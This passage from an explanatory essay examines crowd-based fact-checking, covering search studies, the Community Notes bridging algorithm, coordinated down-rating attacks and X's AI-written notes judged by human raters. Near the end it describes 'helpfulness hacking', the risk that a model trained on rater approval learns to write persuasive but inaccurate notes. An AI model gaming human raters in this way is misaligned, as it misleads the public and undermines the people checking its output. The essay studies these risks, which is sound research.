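| Read the article | 0.46 | 0.42 | 7.7 | over 54 | over 54 |
| Search for evidence | 0.52 | 0.46 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 15.2 |
| Review shared links | 0.52 | 0.51 | 3.8 | 13.6 | over 54 |

The last two rows offer a rare direct look at how shared evidence can reduce a crowd's accuracy. Individually, people who reviewed shared links were as accurate as people who searched for themselves, but in groups of five or more, the searchers did reliably better. The link reviewers agreed with each other more, and their liberal and conservative members were closer together, so agreement would have been a poor guide to which crowd was more accurate.

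This pattern is what correlated errors should produce. As a crowd grows, its correlation with a journalist approaches one rater's correlation divided by the square root of the agreement between raters. For the searchers, that limit is 0.52/√0.46, or about 0.77. For the link reviewers, it is 0.52/√0.51, or about 0.73. That is roughly the score of three journalists, which explains why even 54 link reviewers fell just short of it. The link reviewers agreed more with each other because they saw the same links, but this didn't make them more accurate.

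The search task drove more people away. The researchers needed 2,185 recruits to get 622 qualified raters for it, compared with 1,530 recruits for the reading task and 1,583 for the link-review task. Some of the searchers' advantage over people who only read the article may therefore be due to more diligent raters, and the comparison with the link reviewers has the same weakness.

### When the search engine misleads everyone

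Encouraging people to search online can also make them more likely to believe misinformation. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people judged recent news articles with or without encouragement to search online. In the first, people encouraged to search were 19 percent more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. The increase was 5.7 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 30 to about 36 percent of evaluations.

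In the second experiment the same people judged an article twice, before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6 percent changed their answer to true. Only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false. The effect was about as large when a new group judged the same articles three to six months after publication, so it doesn't occur only when people search before fact-checks have come out.

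In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Belief in false articles was higher among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. Aslett and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the unreliable results caused the belief, because people who type different searches also differ in other ways. But the finding is consistent with the idea of data voids, which are topics or phrases for which a search engine has little credible material to return.

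One article in the experiment warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID lockdowns. None of the participants' searches for famine without the word "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63 percent of those with the word did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so participants who searched for it found other sites repeating the same story. More generally, 77 percent of searches that used a false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21 percent of other searches.

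These readers never spoke to each other and each tried to check the article, but their errors were still correlated because they took their search terms from it. The author of a false claim can exploit this by coining a distinctive phrase and making sure that the pages containing it all agree. A six-point increase could overturn a majority vote only on articles where the crowd was already almost evenly split.

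Searching helped Resnick's crowd and hurt Aslett's, probably in part because the studies used different measures. In Aslett's first experiment, searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points. If searching raises belief in everything, more false articles pass as true, but a correlation can stay the same or even improve. The measures can't fully explain the conflict, though, because in the second experiment searching raised belief in false articles by 7.1 points and in true ones by only about 2, so people became worse at telling them apart. Resnick's raters may also have searched more carefully, because they had passed a test on the instructions and a short political quiz, and had to submit a link to the best evidence they found.

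The effect of searching probably also depends on the topic. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after searching the internet, and their average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Good information about those videos' claims may have been easier to find. Whether a search adds independent evidence depends on what is available, and a rater who knows little about the subject is badly placed to tell whether it has.

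### Agreement with experts is not truth

These studies all measure how well a crowd reproduces professional judgments, but professionals are fallible too, and their disagreements make the crowd look worse than it is. If journalists correlate with each other at 0.65, even a crowd that matched the consensus of a very large panel of journalists would correlate with any one of them at only √0.65, or about 0.81. Eighteen of Resnick's searchers reached 0.74, about 0.07 below that maximum.

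Errors that the professionals share have a less predictable effect. If the crowd makes the same errors, they count as correct answers. If the crowd avoids them, its correct answers count as mistakes. Political bias is an obvious possible source of shared errors. Among Resnick's raters who only read the article, about four liberals matched one journalist, while even 18 conservatives did not. The journalists may have shared the liberals' bias, or the liberals may have known more about the stories. Resnick and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Allen and colleagues chose not to pay raters for agreeing with the fact-checkers, partly because this would have exposed the crowd to the same accusations of bias that fact-checkers face.

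The effort experts put in also affects the benchmark that crowds are compared with. The New York group's fact-checkers did internet research but didn't call original sources, though they often do in their normal work. The group expects that a fuller check would have raised the professional benchmark and widened the crowd's gap with it.

I would not conclude from this that the comparisons are worthless.

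When three professionals research a claim separately and all reach the same verdict, that verdict is probably right. Allen's crowd did best on the articles where all three agreed. The comparisons are least informative about contested claims, where a crowd's judgment would be most valuable.

### From news articles to AI outputs

A crowd's success with Facebook's articles carries over to AI outputs only if similar cues are available. Allen and colleagues describe most of their headlines as implausible, and a reader can notice implausibility in 24 seconds. The publisher's name also helped a little. An AI model's true and false answers have the same name attached and usually the same even tone, so neither cue helps much.

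The articles that Allen and colleagues used were not written to fool the particular people rating them. The New York group's essay contrasts misinformation with Francis Galton's weight-guessing contest, where there was no incentive to disguise the ox's weight. Publishers of false news try to seem credible, but none of them had tested drafts on these raters first, as an adversary with a capable model could. Allen and colleagues also couldn't audit how Facebook had chosen the articles, and they acknowledge that the company might have supplied easy ones. They were somewhat reassured that the crowd did considerably better on an older set of headlines picked by researchers.

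Studies that use AI-written material give less reason for confidence. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) asked people to rate true news about South Africa and AI-written fake news on a scale from 1 (fake) to 5 (true). The paper reports average distances from the ideal rating, which imply that South Africans gave the fake articles about 3.5 on average and the true ones about 3.4, while people from other countries gave them about 3.2 and 2.9. Both groups found the fake news slightly more believable than the real news. These are averages over all the articles, so participants may well have caught some of the fakes, but a larger crowd would not have corrected the averages.

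Medical answers show a similar pattern. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had 300 people without medical training evaluate doctors' and an AI model's answers to health questions. Physicians had sorted the AI's answers into high and low accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors', and they considered even the inaccurate ones about as valid as the doctors' answers. The high average rating for inaccurate answers is a sign that many participants erred in the same direction.

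Experts may be harder to mislead with persuasive AI outputs than laypeople. In a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an AI's explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. A lay crowd that matches professional fact-checkers on ordinary news could therefore do much worse than they do on convincingly written errors, and testing the crowd only on ordinary news would not reveal the gap.

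### Invited raters and volunteers

Allen and colleagues assigned articles to their raters at random and argue that this makes a crowd much harder to infiltrate than one whose members choose what to rate. Suppose an attacker controls 5,000 of a platform's million accounts. If the platform invites 26 accounts at random to judge an article, the panel has about a 12 percent chance of including at least one of the attacker's accounts and less than a 1 percent chance of including two or more. If anyone may vote on anything, all 5,000 can vote on the same article. The platform can also screen out suspicious accounts before it invites them.

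Inviting judges at random doesn't keep fooled people off the panel, because they will appear on it as often as they do in the population. Balancing the panel politically doesn't help much either. Allen and colleagues expect partisan distortions to cancel in a balanced crowd because Democrats and Republicans would push in opposite directions, but a false answer that appeals to both parties would push them in the same direction.

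Their results also don't show what a crowd of volunteers would do. "We haven't yet tested this in an environment where anyone can opt in," Jennifer Allen told MIT News when the study came out. Her co-author David Rand worried that only people who wanted to game the system would take part, but he was more concerned that hardly anyone would.

A recent trial in Australia supports some of that concern. Kruger, Howe and Saletta (2026), in *Monitoring misinformation, building discernment*, trained volunteers to find and classify misleading posts during the 2025 federal election. Of the 419 people who signed up, only 90 contributed anything, and those 90 leaned left. On 30 posts that the crowd had labelled true or false, an independent assessor agreed with it 81 percent of the time. Luck could explain much of this agreement, because the crowd had labelled 24 of the 30 posts false, and two people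 who mostly answer "false" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.42, implying that chance alone would have produced agreement on about two-thirds of the posts.

The volunteers could also see each other's classifications before entering their own, so their votes were not independent. About nine people, roughly a tenth of the active participants, supplied 70 percent of the assessments.

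## Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes also relies on volunteers, so its results depend partly on who chooses to rate. Twitter launched the system in 2021 as Birdwatch, and its first rule for approving notes did not account for this. A note qualified once 84 percent of its ratings were "helpful", so it could pass because only people on one side of politics had rated it.

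Twitter replaced that rule with a bridging algorithm, which approves a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it well. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the design and the company's own tests of it. X still uses the same basic model. Meta started from X's code when it built Community Notes for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but it now combines separate measures of helpfulness and consensus, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025).

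### How a note gets its score

The algorithm turns each rating into a number: 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". It then models the rating that user u gives note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n.

- μ is the same for every rating and reflects how willing raters in general are to call a note helpful.
- i_u, the user's intercept, is that rater's leniency.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's slant. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If the signs differ, it goes down.
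- i_n, the note's intercept, is the appeal that remains after the other terms have explained what they can.

The algorithm's input is a large, mostly empty table of who rated which note and how, with no labels for who is on the left or the right. The algorithm looks for the values of μ, i and f that best reproduce those ratings. People who keep rating the same notes the same way end up with similar values of f_u, which in practice mostly track politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analyzed 135 million ratings and found that the algorithm captures the main polarizing dimension in the 13 countries they studied. One number describes a person's opinions only crudely, but adding a second barely improved the predictions in the Birdwatch data.

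Community Notes makes one decision for everybody, so it drops the terms that depend on the rater and uses i_n as the note's score. A film recommendation service could use the whole formula to predict what each user will like.

The fitting procedure also penalizes large values, minimizing the squared prediction errors plus 0.15 times the squares of the intercepts and 0.03 times the squares of the viewpoints and slants. Explaining a rating by the note's slant therefore adds a smaller penalty than explaining it by the note's own merit. Suppose that everyone who rates a note has f_u = 1, and that their ratings average 0.6 above what μ and their leniency predict. A high i_n or a high f_n would fit these ratings equally well, but the penalties make the model assign five times as much of the surplus to f_n as to i_n, so the note's score is at most 0.1. To score higher, the note needs approval from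 people whose viewpoints don't already explain that approval.

The penalties also pull i_n toward zero. This effect, called shrinkage, is strongest for notes with few ratings. If the penalty on a note weighed as much as three ratings, for instance, a note with a raw surplus of 0.5 would score 0.31 after five ratings and 0.49 after a hundred.

In the original design, a note appeared in public only if it had an intercept of at least 0.40 and at least five ratings from people who had each rated at least ten notes. A note with an intercept of −0.08 or below counted as "not helpful", and anything in between needed more ratings. The 0.40 threshold has lasted. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), based on the code and documentation that X had published by June 2025, gives the basic criterion as an intercept above 0.40 and a slant between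 −0.5 and 0.5.

The algorithm fits its model twice. After the first fit, it removes raters whose early ratings matched the provisional outcomes less than 66 percent of the time. This removes careless raters, but it also treats disagreement with the outcome as a sign of poor judgment. If the crowd approves a false note, the raters who spotted the mistake end up with worse records. Under the original rules, a rater with only one or two counted ratings was removed after a single mismatch.

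### Three notes and two camps

This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Raters fall into two camps, A with f_u = 1 and B with f_u = −1. μ + i_u is 0.3 for everyone, and each note has so many ratings that shrinkage hardly matters.

| Note | "Helpful" in camp A | "Helpful" in camp B | i_n | f_n | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted | 90% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.40 | Not displayed |
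| True | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0 | Displayed |
| False but persuasive | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0 | Displayed |

For the slanted note, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 in camp A and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1 in camp B, which matches the ratings. If camp A is more active and supplies three-quarters of the ratings, 70 percent of all ratings are "helpful", and the note would easily win a majority vote. Its intercept is still 0.20, because the model attributes the difference between the camps to slant. Allen and colleagues had to balance their crowds by party, but a bridging algorithm can correct for an unbalanced crowd as long as some people from each camp take part.

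The other two notes have identical ratings, so any rule that uses only these ratings must give them the same score. A fifth of each camp disliked the false note. Some of those people may know exactly what is wrong with it, but their ratings look the same as those of people who disliked the true note because of its tone.

In the formula for averages, s stood for the error that all judges share on one item. With two camps, there is also an error that pushes them in opposite directions, as when each camp believes whatever flatters its own side. Bridging filters out this second error because the slant term absorbs it. An error that pushes both camps the same way still goes into i_n, where it can't be distinguished from merit.

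Bridging, which requires agreement between opposed groups, improves on majority voting because someone who persuades only one group gains little. But persuading both groups equally gains as much as it would under a simple average, so the value of bridging against a persuasive model depends on whether the groups respond to it differently.

The benefit of requiring agreement also depends on the subject. The camps come from past disagreements, most of them political. Conservatives and liberals may have no reason to differ on the correct dose of a drug or the date of a treaty, in which case f_n is near zero and the score is little more than an average adjusted for each rater's leniency.

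### What Twitter's own tests measured

Wojcik and colleagues tested the bridging algorithm by showing Twitter users posts that Birdwatch contributors had annotated, with or without a note. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the algorithm were 41 percent less likely to agree with the post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the old 84 percent rule reduced agreement by 22 percent. Democrats rated the algorithm's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about 10 points more. In a second survey, in April 2022, the reduction in agreement was 26 percent, with no significant difference between the parties.

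This is good evidence that the method finds notes acceptable to both sides, but weaker evidence that the notes were accurate. Wojcik and colleagues call a note "objectively informative" if it improves readers' understanding. However, their surveys measured whether readers became less likely to agree with the post, so a false note that made readers doubt a true post would also have scored well.

### How accurate the displayed notes are

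A team led by the University of California San Diego checked the accuracy of a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022. The reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. They judged 97 percent of the notes entirely accurate, 2 percent partly accurate and 0.5 percent (one note) inaccurate. ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024) reports that 49 percent of the notes cited highly credible sources and 44 percent moderately credible ones.

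These results are excellent, but vaccines are a favorable topic. Scientists had studied them intensively, and fact-checkers had already answered many of the false claims, so a note-writer could often find a reliable source within minutes. The sample also dates from before X opened the system to AI note-writers, so it provides little evidence about notes that a program has tuned to please raters.

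Thompson's *Fact-check? True!* (2026) makes a broader comparison, using 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok to check. It treats Grok's verdict as the benchmark and counts notes that flag the post as misleading.

| | Posts Grok judged true | Posts Grok judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote a note flagging the post | 10.0% | 25.4% |
| Share of those posts on which such a note appeared | 15.5% | 27.5% |
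| Posts with a displayed flag, as a share of all | 1.6% | 7.0% |

The last row is the product of the first two. A post that Grok judged false was about 4.5 times as likely to carry a displayed flag as one it judged true. Writers accounted for more of that difference than raters did. Writers were 2.5 times as likely to flag a post judged false, and flags on those posts were 1.8 times as likely to be approved by the raters and the algorithm.

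Thompson found that 37.4 percent of the displayed flags on true posts addressed framing, context or side details rather than the main claim, so not every such flag is a mistake. Grok is also an imperfect check because it makes errors of its own. In the Boston case it apparently took a false date from an unapproved note, so some of its agreement with the notes may come from using them as a source.

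The crowd's accuracy depends partly on professional fact-checkers. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, examined 664,000 English notes and found that at least 5 percent linked to a professional fact-check. The figure was 7 percent for notes that raters found helpful and 1 percent for those they found unhelpful. Notes on conspiracy theories and other broad narratives were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers, probably because such claims are hard to answer in a few sentences.

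Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful community moderation relies heavily on fact-checkers. But only 7 percent of helpful notes link to fact-checkers, which is too few to establish heavy reliance. Still, the dependence may be greatest where lay judges most need help. When a false claim is new, or comes from an AI answering a question nobody has asked before, there may be no fact-check to cite. The dependence also limits how far Community Notes can serve as evidence about unaided crowds.

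### Failing to reach a verdict

Wrong notes seem to be much rarer than missing ones. In the data that Borenstein and colleagues downloaded, contributors had written about 1.5 million notes by January 2025. About 135,000 had the status "helpful", 51,000 were "not helpful", and the remaining 1.3 million, or 87 percent, had neither status. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* reports that 10.9 percent of proposed notes are visible on X. Notes that do appear often come late. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours, and by then most people who will ever see the post have seen it.

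Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, looked for posts on X that made false claims about the elections and found that 93.1 percent had no displayed Community Note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that only 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 188. The percentage describes the posts NewsGuard sampled, not all false election claims on X (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims*, 2026).

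Coverage on Instagram appears to be lower still. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an analysis for Indicator, looked at posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. On Instagram, 3.0 percent of those posts had a corrective note, compared with 20.5 percent on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as its former US fact-checking program did, and that its system is younger than X's. Both figures can be right, because Meta's contributors may be writing notes about other things. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examined 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the midterms. About a quarter concerned US politics, and many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

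The figures for X range from about 7 percent to 20.5 percent because the samples differ. AFP had already published a fact-check on every post in its sample, so note-writers had something to cite, and some of those posts had been online for more than a year.

The bridging rule explains only part of the gap. In Thompson's data, about 75 percent of the posts that Grok judged false had no flagging note, so the raters had nothing to approve. Another 18 percent had a note that wasn't displayed. The two problems may make each other worse. Truong and colleagues cite evidence that people whose notes never appear are less likely to keep contributing, and that the share of writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63 percent in early 2023 to 44 percent in late 2024.

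Sparse ratings explain some of the missing verdicts. Truong and colleagues ran X's algorithm on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they had set. The algorithm held back only 1.3 percent of the helpful notes when every rater rated every note, but roughly 40 percent when ratings were as sparse as they are on X, even under favorable conditions and with only honest raters.

### Whether caution is the price of trust

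Defenders of the system answer that its caution is deliberate. Wojcik and colleagues preferred missing a good note to displaying a bad one, because bad notes would damage the community and Twitter's reputation. A wrong note is worse than no note because it adds a second falsehood and gives it the crowd's authority. Li and colleagues, who include members of X's Community Notes team, argue that people trust the notes because a diverse group of humans decides which ones appear. A lower threshold would let more slanted notes through. The side those notes targeted might then stop taking part, and the system needs ratings from both sides to find notes they agree on.

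This is a reasonable defense of leaving many notes unpublished, but it is weaker because the unpublished notes aren't a random selection. If a true note embarrasses camp A's candidate, 90 percent of camp B might rate it helpful but only 40 percent of camp A. With the same baseline as before, its intercept is 0.35, so it stays hidden because one side dislikes it, even though its evidence may be as good as that of any published note. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that the system moderates polarizing content too little by design, with risks for elections. ISD, a research organization that studies disinformation, likewise concludes from more than a year of X's data that the features that make the system credible also limit it on polarizing posts.

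Requiring opposed camps to agree also protects against only one of the two kinds of failure, because it doesn't help when both camps believe something false. The algorithm then produces a verdict easily, and the note it displays looks especially trustworthy because both sides endorsed it.

When the crowd reaches no verdict, the effect depends on the default. On X, a note without enough agreement stays off the post. A company that used a bridging algorithm to check its AI's answers could release every answer the crowd had not rejected, but this would let through answers on which the crowd was undecided. If it instead withheld every answer that lacked agreement across camps, slanted answers would rarely get out, but most good answers would also be withheld if rates of agreement were similar to those on X.

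### Hostile raters and X's safeguards

Truong and colleagues also simulated raters who set out to suppress helpful notes. When coordinated hostile raters made up roughly 20 percent of the crowd, none of the helpful notes they targeted appeared, while other notes were hardly affected. If the honest raters were polarized or preferred to rate notes from one side, hostile raters making up 5 to 19 percent of the crowd were enough to block nine in ten of the targeted notes. The filter for unreliable raters worked only while the hostile group was small.

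A fifth of the roughly 1.15 million raters in X's June 2025 data would be about 230,000 accounts. But far fewer people rate any one note, and organized down-rating happens. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that lost its "helpful" status after the owner of a large Telegram channel asked subscribers to rate it down.

The simulated attack mainly kept helpful notes from receiving a verdict, so they weren't displayed. Hostile raters had little effect on how many unhelpful notes got through, but with the helpful ones gone, unhelpful notes made up most or all of those still displayed in the targeted group. A second limitation is that the simulation doesn't model whether notes are true. It defines a note's "true helpfulness" as how well honest raters would receive it apart from their viewpoints, so a false note that appealed to everyone would count as helpful. The simulation therefore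 tests resistance to sabotage but not to false notes that persuade raters of all viewpoints.

X has added several safeguards. New contributors have to rate ten notes before their ratings may count, and according to X's guide, the system filters out people whose helpfulness scores are too low. Since March 2025, every note that qualifies has had to wait 30 minutes while more ratings come in. X says a note can wait up to three hours if a statistical model predicts it will lose its status. This extra delay also slows notes that turn out to keep their status, and X allows it to affect as many as 60 percent of them.

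In May 2025, X extended its checks for coordination between writers and raters. According to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025), when the scoring system detects "anomalous correlations in ratings", those ratings no longer help a note become public. This check targets people who act together, so it doesn't address cases where readers each sincerely believe a false note.

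Outsiders can test many of these claims because X publishes its code and releases the notes, ratings and contributor data daily. Researchers who wrote to Meta's Oversight Board (2025), which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, say this openness made their own analysis possible. They add that public criticism of the system's slowness led X to pilot a new scoring method in November 2025.

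Meta's *Community Notes* sets out rules similar to X's: contributors need an account more than six months old, their ratings count only after they have submitted ten, and a note needs agreement among people who normally disagree. But Meta is less open than X. Mantzarlis found that it publishes only a dashboard of some 40 recent notes, without the ratings others would need to check how the algorithm reached its decisions. When Meta asked the Oversight Board where it should not introduce the system, the Board replied that its recommendations were "necessarily conditional" without sufficient testing and detailed data on how the algorithm performs in practice.

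## Human raters judging notes written by AI

In September 2025, X began letting AI programs write Community Notes while keeping the raters human. This has become the largest working case of ordinary people approving or rejecting AI-written text. Volunteers rate the programs' notes alongside notes by people, and the same bridging algorithm decides which ones the public sees. Raters like the AI notes, but hardly anyone has measured whether the notes are accurate.

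### How X admits AI writers

X's engineers describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, September 2026). A new program first writes at least 50 trial notes that raters never see. The notes go through three tests, none of which checks whether they are true. At least 95 percent must have working links, and at least 98 percent must pass an automated check for harassment and abuse. A small model trained on past ratings then scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claims and avoids opinion, and the program fails if too many of its notes score well below notes that raters have approved.

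Once admitted, a program gets a daily quota that depends on its hit rate. This is the number of its notes that raters approved minus the number they rejected, divided by the number it wrote. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows the maximum of 500. If eight of the last ten verdicts on its notes are "not helpful", the quota drops to two. Programs choose from posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by showing doubt less directly, such as by asking Grok whether the post is true. Of the 65 accounts that had begun the admission process, 32 went on to publish notes and 19 were still active.

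Purple text on the rating form labels a note as AI-generated, so ratings may reflect raters' attitudes to AI as well as their opinion of the note.

### The same posts, two kinds of writer

Li and Bakker (2026) made the most careful comparison in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 through January 2026. It searched the web and X for evidence, then decided whether each post needed a note. It skipped 29 percent of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and another 7 percent for lack of evidence. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, but only 814 posts had both AI and human notes. The data contain 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

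| Raters' viewpoint | Average share rating an AI note "helpful" | Average share rating a human note "helpful" |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Center | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Li and Bakker also fitted a statistical model that allows for lenient raters and for differences between notes. On the algorithm's scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored 0.104 higher than human ones at the political center. For a rater with viewpoint f, which is negative on the left and positive on the right, the estimated advantage is

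0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f².

This gives 0.100 at f = −0.5 but only 0.013 at f = 0.5, and the model predicts that human notes do better beyond about 0.55 on the right. The choice of sources may be one reason. Reuters appeared in 7.7 percent of the AI notes and 1.6 percent of the human ones, and the BBC appeared in 4.2 and 1.1 percent, respectively. Some conservatives may distrust those outlets, or they may dislike notes labelled as AI, but the study can't separate the two explanations.

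AI notes' advantage looks modest when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. Raters gave both notes the same rating in 71 percent of these comparisons, preferred the AI note in 15.8 percent, and preferred the human note in 13.2 percent.

### Why fewer AI notes appeared

Despite their better ratings, 13.07 percent of the AI notes appeared publicly, compared with 18.02 percent of the human notes. Timing explains much of this gap. People can write a note as soon as they see a post, but X offers the post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came before the AI ones. Earlier notes have more time to collect ratings, and human notes received a median of 51, compared with 22 for AI notes. Because the scoring formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero, a late note can miss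 the threshold even if its raters liked it as much as an earlier note's raters did.

Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, so that each note on that post had the same judges and the same number of ratings, then reran X's scoring algorithm. AI notes averaged 0.21 on the helpfulness score and human notes 0.18. After adjusting for differences between posts, the gap was 0.019, small but statistically significant. So few ratings remained that only 2.4 percent of the AI notes and 1.9 percent of the human ones would have appeared, and chance could explain that difference. The method can't remove the effect of reading order, since what someone learns from one note may affect how they judge the next.

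Two simpler checks suggest that AI and human notes appear about equally often when they have similar exposure. Among notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, 21.6 percent of AI notes and 22.8 percent of human notes appeared. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the figures were 27.9 and 27.0 percent. But raters rejected AI notes less often. In the full sample, 1.1 percent of AI notes ended up as "not helpful", compared with 4.1 percent of human notes.

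A study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, seems to contradict the 13 and 18 percent figures. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, Purnell (2026) analyzed 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026 and found that 18.0 percent of AI notes appeared, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. The difference probably comes from the choice of posts. AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged, whereas people also write notes on obscure posts that few raters see. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, human notes appeared about twice as often as they did across the whole platform.

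Purnell also found that, among notes that had received a verdict, raters approved 88.8 percent of the AI notes and 68.5 percent of the human ones. This removes the problem of unrated notes, but a program can raise its approval rate by deleting notes that are doing badly before they get a verdict, as X's own program now does.

### Who writes the notes now

AI programs write a quickly growing share of notes. Purnell found that they wrote 0.2 percent of proposed notes in September 2025 and 12.7 percent in March 2026. By June, according to Miller and colleagues, a single program called the Community Writer was writing 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of displayed notes.

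X itself runs the Community Writer. In May, Indicator described the leading AI writers as the work of "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", and it was not clear that X operated most of them until the September paper and posts by X's staff. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that six accounts powered by the Community Writer wrote more than 90 percent of all AI notes that September, and 55 percent of all the notes rated helpful. Human writers make mistakes for many different reasons, but a flaw in this one program can recur in thousands of notes, so the raters' judgment matters more than it did when thousands of people wrote the notes.

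Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day grew 86 percent between the beginning of September 2025 and September 20, 2026. They describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, but the number of displayed notes from accounts other than X's six fell by about a sixth. For every 100 notes displayed daily before AI writers arrived, 186 were displayed a year later, and X's six accounts wrote about 102 of those, leaving 84 from everyone else. AI writers may have drawn raters' attention away from human notes. The fall may also continue an older trend, since *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had been declining since May 2024.

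Large gaps in coverage remain despite the growth. AI programs had already been writing notes for a year when NewsGuard found that most of the false election posts in its sample had none.

### A limited supply of raters

Writing notes now takes little effort, but rating them still takes people's time. DiResta reports that 88 percent of notes remain without a verdict, a share that has hardly changed in three years. According to Miller and colleagues, a note needs about ten ratings in practice before it can appear, and 54 percent of the notes without a verdict have fewer than that.

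In four weeks of June 2026, the Community Writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts. If these were 41 percent of all proposed notes, raters had nearly 100,000 new notes to consider, compared with about 60,000 in September 2025. Li and colleagues, who proposed the system in a 2025 paper, had warned that AI writers could overload the raters.

X responds by predicting the raters' verdicts and sparing them the notes they would probably reject. One model picks posts that are likely to end up with an approved note. Two others write up to three drafts each, and X keeps the draft from each model with the highest automated score. Several more models then screen these drafts. The Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes in June, and the screening removed roughly five-sixths of them before any rater saw them. After publication, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute and can delete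 a note after three ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail.

These measures save a lot of effort. The program's notes received 22 percent of all ratings but made up 52 percent of displayed notes. Purnell found a similar difference for AI writers in general, with 304 ratings for each displayed AI note and 908 for each displayed human one. Those figures include ratings of notes that were never displayed, so they don't mean that raters examined each displayed AI note only a third as closely.

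Screening notes by predicted rater approval can't correct the raters' own mistakes. Suppose a program drafts 1,000 notes, 100 of them false, and raters would reject 90 of the false notes and approve the rest. A filter that predicted their verdicts perfectly would remove those 90 in advance, but the ten persuasive false notes would still appear. Raters would then approve every note they saw, which would look like a great improvement in quality, even though the public would see the same notes as before.

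### Helpfulness hacking

Li and colleagues use the term "helpfulness hacking" for the risk that a model rewarded for high ratings will learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. They expect this risk to grow as models get better at assembling seemingly solid evidence for almost any claim, making errors harder for raters to spot.

The conditions for this already exist on X. Miller and colleagues say that one of the Community Writer's two writing models, a version of Grok, was specially trained on what people had previously found helpful. That doesn't show that its notes are misleading, and the program also has safeguards based on evidence rather than popularity. For example, one screening model compares images of the post with images of the cited pages. A note that describes a video as old has to cite a page containing the same video. This check would probably have stopped the false note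 about Boston Common.

The reasons raters give for their votes are some evidence of what they reward. Li and Bakker compared the optional tags raters attached to AI and human notes on the same posts. The first two rows cover ratings of "helpful" or "somewhat helpful", and the others cover "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful".

| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
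| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

Raters saw AI notes as better sourced and more neutral than human notes. Raters who criticized a note were about equally likely to call it incorrect whether an AI or a person wrote it. Because AI notes had fewer critics, a smaller share of all their raters probably thought they were wrong. But the clearest differences were in sources and tone, and a false note can also cite a reputable site in a neutral tone.

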